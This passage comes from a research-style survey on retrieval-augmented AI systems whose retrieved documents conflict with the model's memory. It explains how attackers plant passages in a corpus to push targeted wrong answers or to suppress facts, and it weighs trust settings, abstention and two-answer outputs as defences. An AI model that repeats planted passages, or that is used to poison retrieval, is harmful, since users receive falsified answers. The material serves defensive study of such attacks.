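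### When an attacker sets the share

So far π has described a whole deployment, but in a targeted attack it varies by question. Jung and colleagues planted 1,000 passages, ten for each of 100 questions, in the Natural Questions corpus, where they made up 0.037% of the total. The system retrieved only five passages per question, and the planted ones broke RobustRAG's assumption that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious. A tiny share of the corpus can therefore make up most of the passages retrieved for the targeted questions.

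An operator who checked a random sample of ordinary questions would probably find no planted passages, and might reasonably set π to 0.99. In the example with 80% accurate memory, the document would then be right in 95% of conflicts, so following it would be the best policy on average. The attack would then succeed on nearly every targeted question, while average accuracy would hardly change. On GRACE, Qwen's system scored −63.7 on false contexts with π set to 0.99, almost the same as the plain prompt's −63.9.

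The operator could instead plan for the worst case, in which an attacker controls the whole context for a question and π is zero for that question. In the worked example, always using memory scores 60 whatever the attacker does, answering only when the sources agree can fall to 0, and following the document can fall to −100. Memory is the safest choice in this worst case, but it gives up everything that retrieval adds. The 60 is also an average over all questions, and an attacker can pick those where the model's memory is wrong or empty.

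Attackers also choose what a false context looks like, so the assumption that wrong contexts are alike everywhere fails. GRACE's false facts are often easy to doubt. In one, Vladimir Lenin wrote *The Double Helix*, and 15% of the wrong-branch contexts use George Washington as the false answer. A CorruptRAG passage, which presents the right answer as outdated, would probably be harder to reject. It could also influence the model's notes, because the model sees the context while writing them. *Don't Pick a Winner* describes the system as "not a defence against a targeted attack".

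An operator who can't measure how much of the retrieved text is planted may still know who can add documents. The researchers suggest setting π to 0.9 or more for curated material and 0.25 for unverified material. A system could set π separately for each source, giving a manual that only a few employees can edit a higher value than a public forum. This wouldn't stop an insider from planting text, but it would keep thousands of reliable pages elsewhere in the corpus from raising the trust placed in a forum post.

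### Declining to answer

When the two sources conflict, a system can also decline to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 0.5 when c is 1 and 0.8 when c is 4. In the worked example where 90% of contexts are right, the document is right in 64% of conflicts, so a system should follow it when c is 1 and decline when c is 4. A medical service should therefore decline more often than a trivia game, because its errors do more harm.

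Declining to answer when no answer had a probability above one half raised the proposed system's score on GRACE from 39.4 to 45.3 with Qwen and from 30.3 to 35.0 with Llama. But a strict threshold helps little when the probabilities are unreliable. With errors limited to 5% of its answers, the Qwen version could answer at most 93% of ClashEval questions when every document was genuine, but only 16% when a tenth of the documents had been altered.

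A simpler approach is to tell the model to decline when the context isn't good enough. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small open models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) with questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. When none of the five passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the time. When one passage supported a planted wrong answer and the other four supported no answer, they answered 41.6% of the time. Of those responses, 63% repeated the planted answer and only 3% were right. Having the models reason step by step first made little difference.

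Setiawan explains that such a prompt has the model judge whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. A planted passage makes the context look sufficient because it supplies an answer.

Comparing the context's answer with a closed-book answer worked better. The system declined to answer if the two differed and the model's stated confidence in its closed-book answer was at least 50 out of 100. With this rule, the models answered for 13.3% of misleading contexts, down from 41.6%, but the rule also discarded many correct answers when the passages were genuine. A variant used a separate model to test whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer. It kept more of the correct answers but failed when the closed-book answer was wrong in the same way as the planted passage.

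Declining to answer also helps attackers who want to hide a fact rather than replace it, since they only have to plant a contradiction.

### Showing both answers

The proposed system's third step already produces a two-part answer that the system can show to the user. For the Steinbeck question, it wrote that the answer in the provided information was the Alabama Hall of Fame but that, as far as it knew, Steinbeck had received the Nobel Prize in Literature.

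On wrong-branch contexts, Qwen gave a wrong answer without any warning of a conflict on 69% of questions with the plain prompt and 11% with this format. For Llama, the share fell from 26% to 14%. Qwen included the right answer somewhere in its output 64% of the time with this format, compared with 3% with the plain prompt.

In the OpenAI example, the user would see Altman's name next to Cook's, or next to the successor's if the company had actually replaced him. As with DisentQA, the user would still have to find out which answer is right, for instance by checking who published the page, but the system wouldn't have to discard a true report.

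Warnings are less useful when false contexts are rare. Qwen's system reported a conflict for 77% of wrong-branch contexts and 13% of clean ones. If 1% of contexts were false, about 0.8% of all questions would produce a justified warning and 12.6% would produce a warning about a correct context. Only about one warning in 17 would then point to a false context, and users might soon learn to ignore the warnings. The researchers haven't tested whether people read them or act on them.
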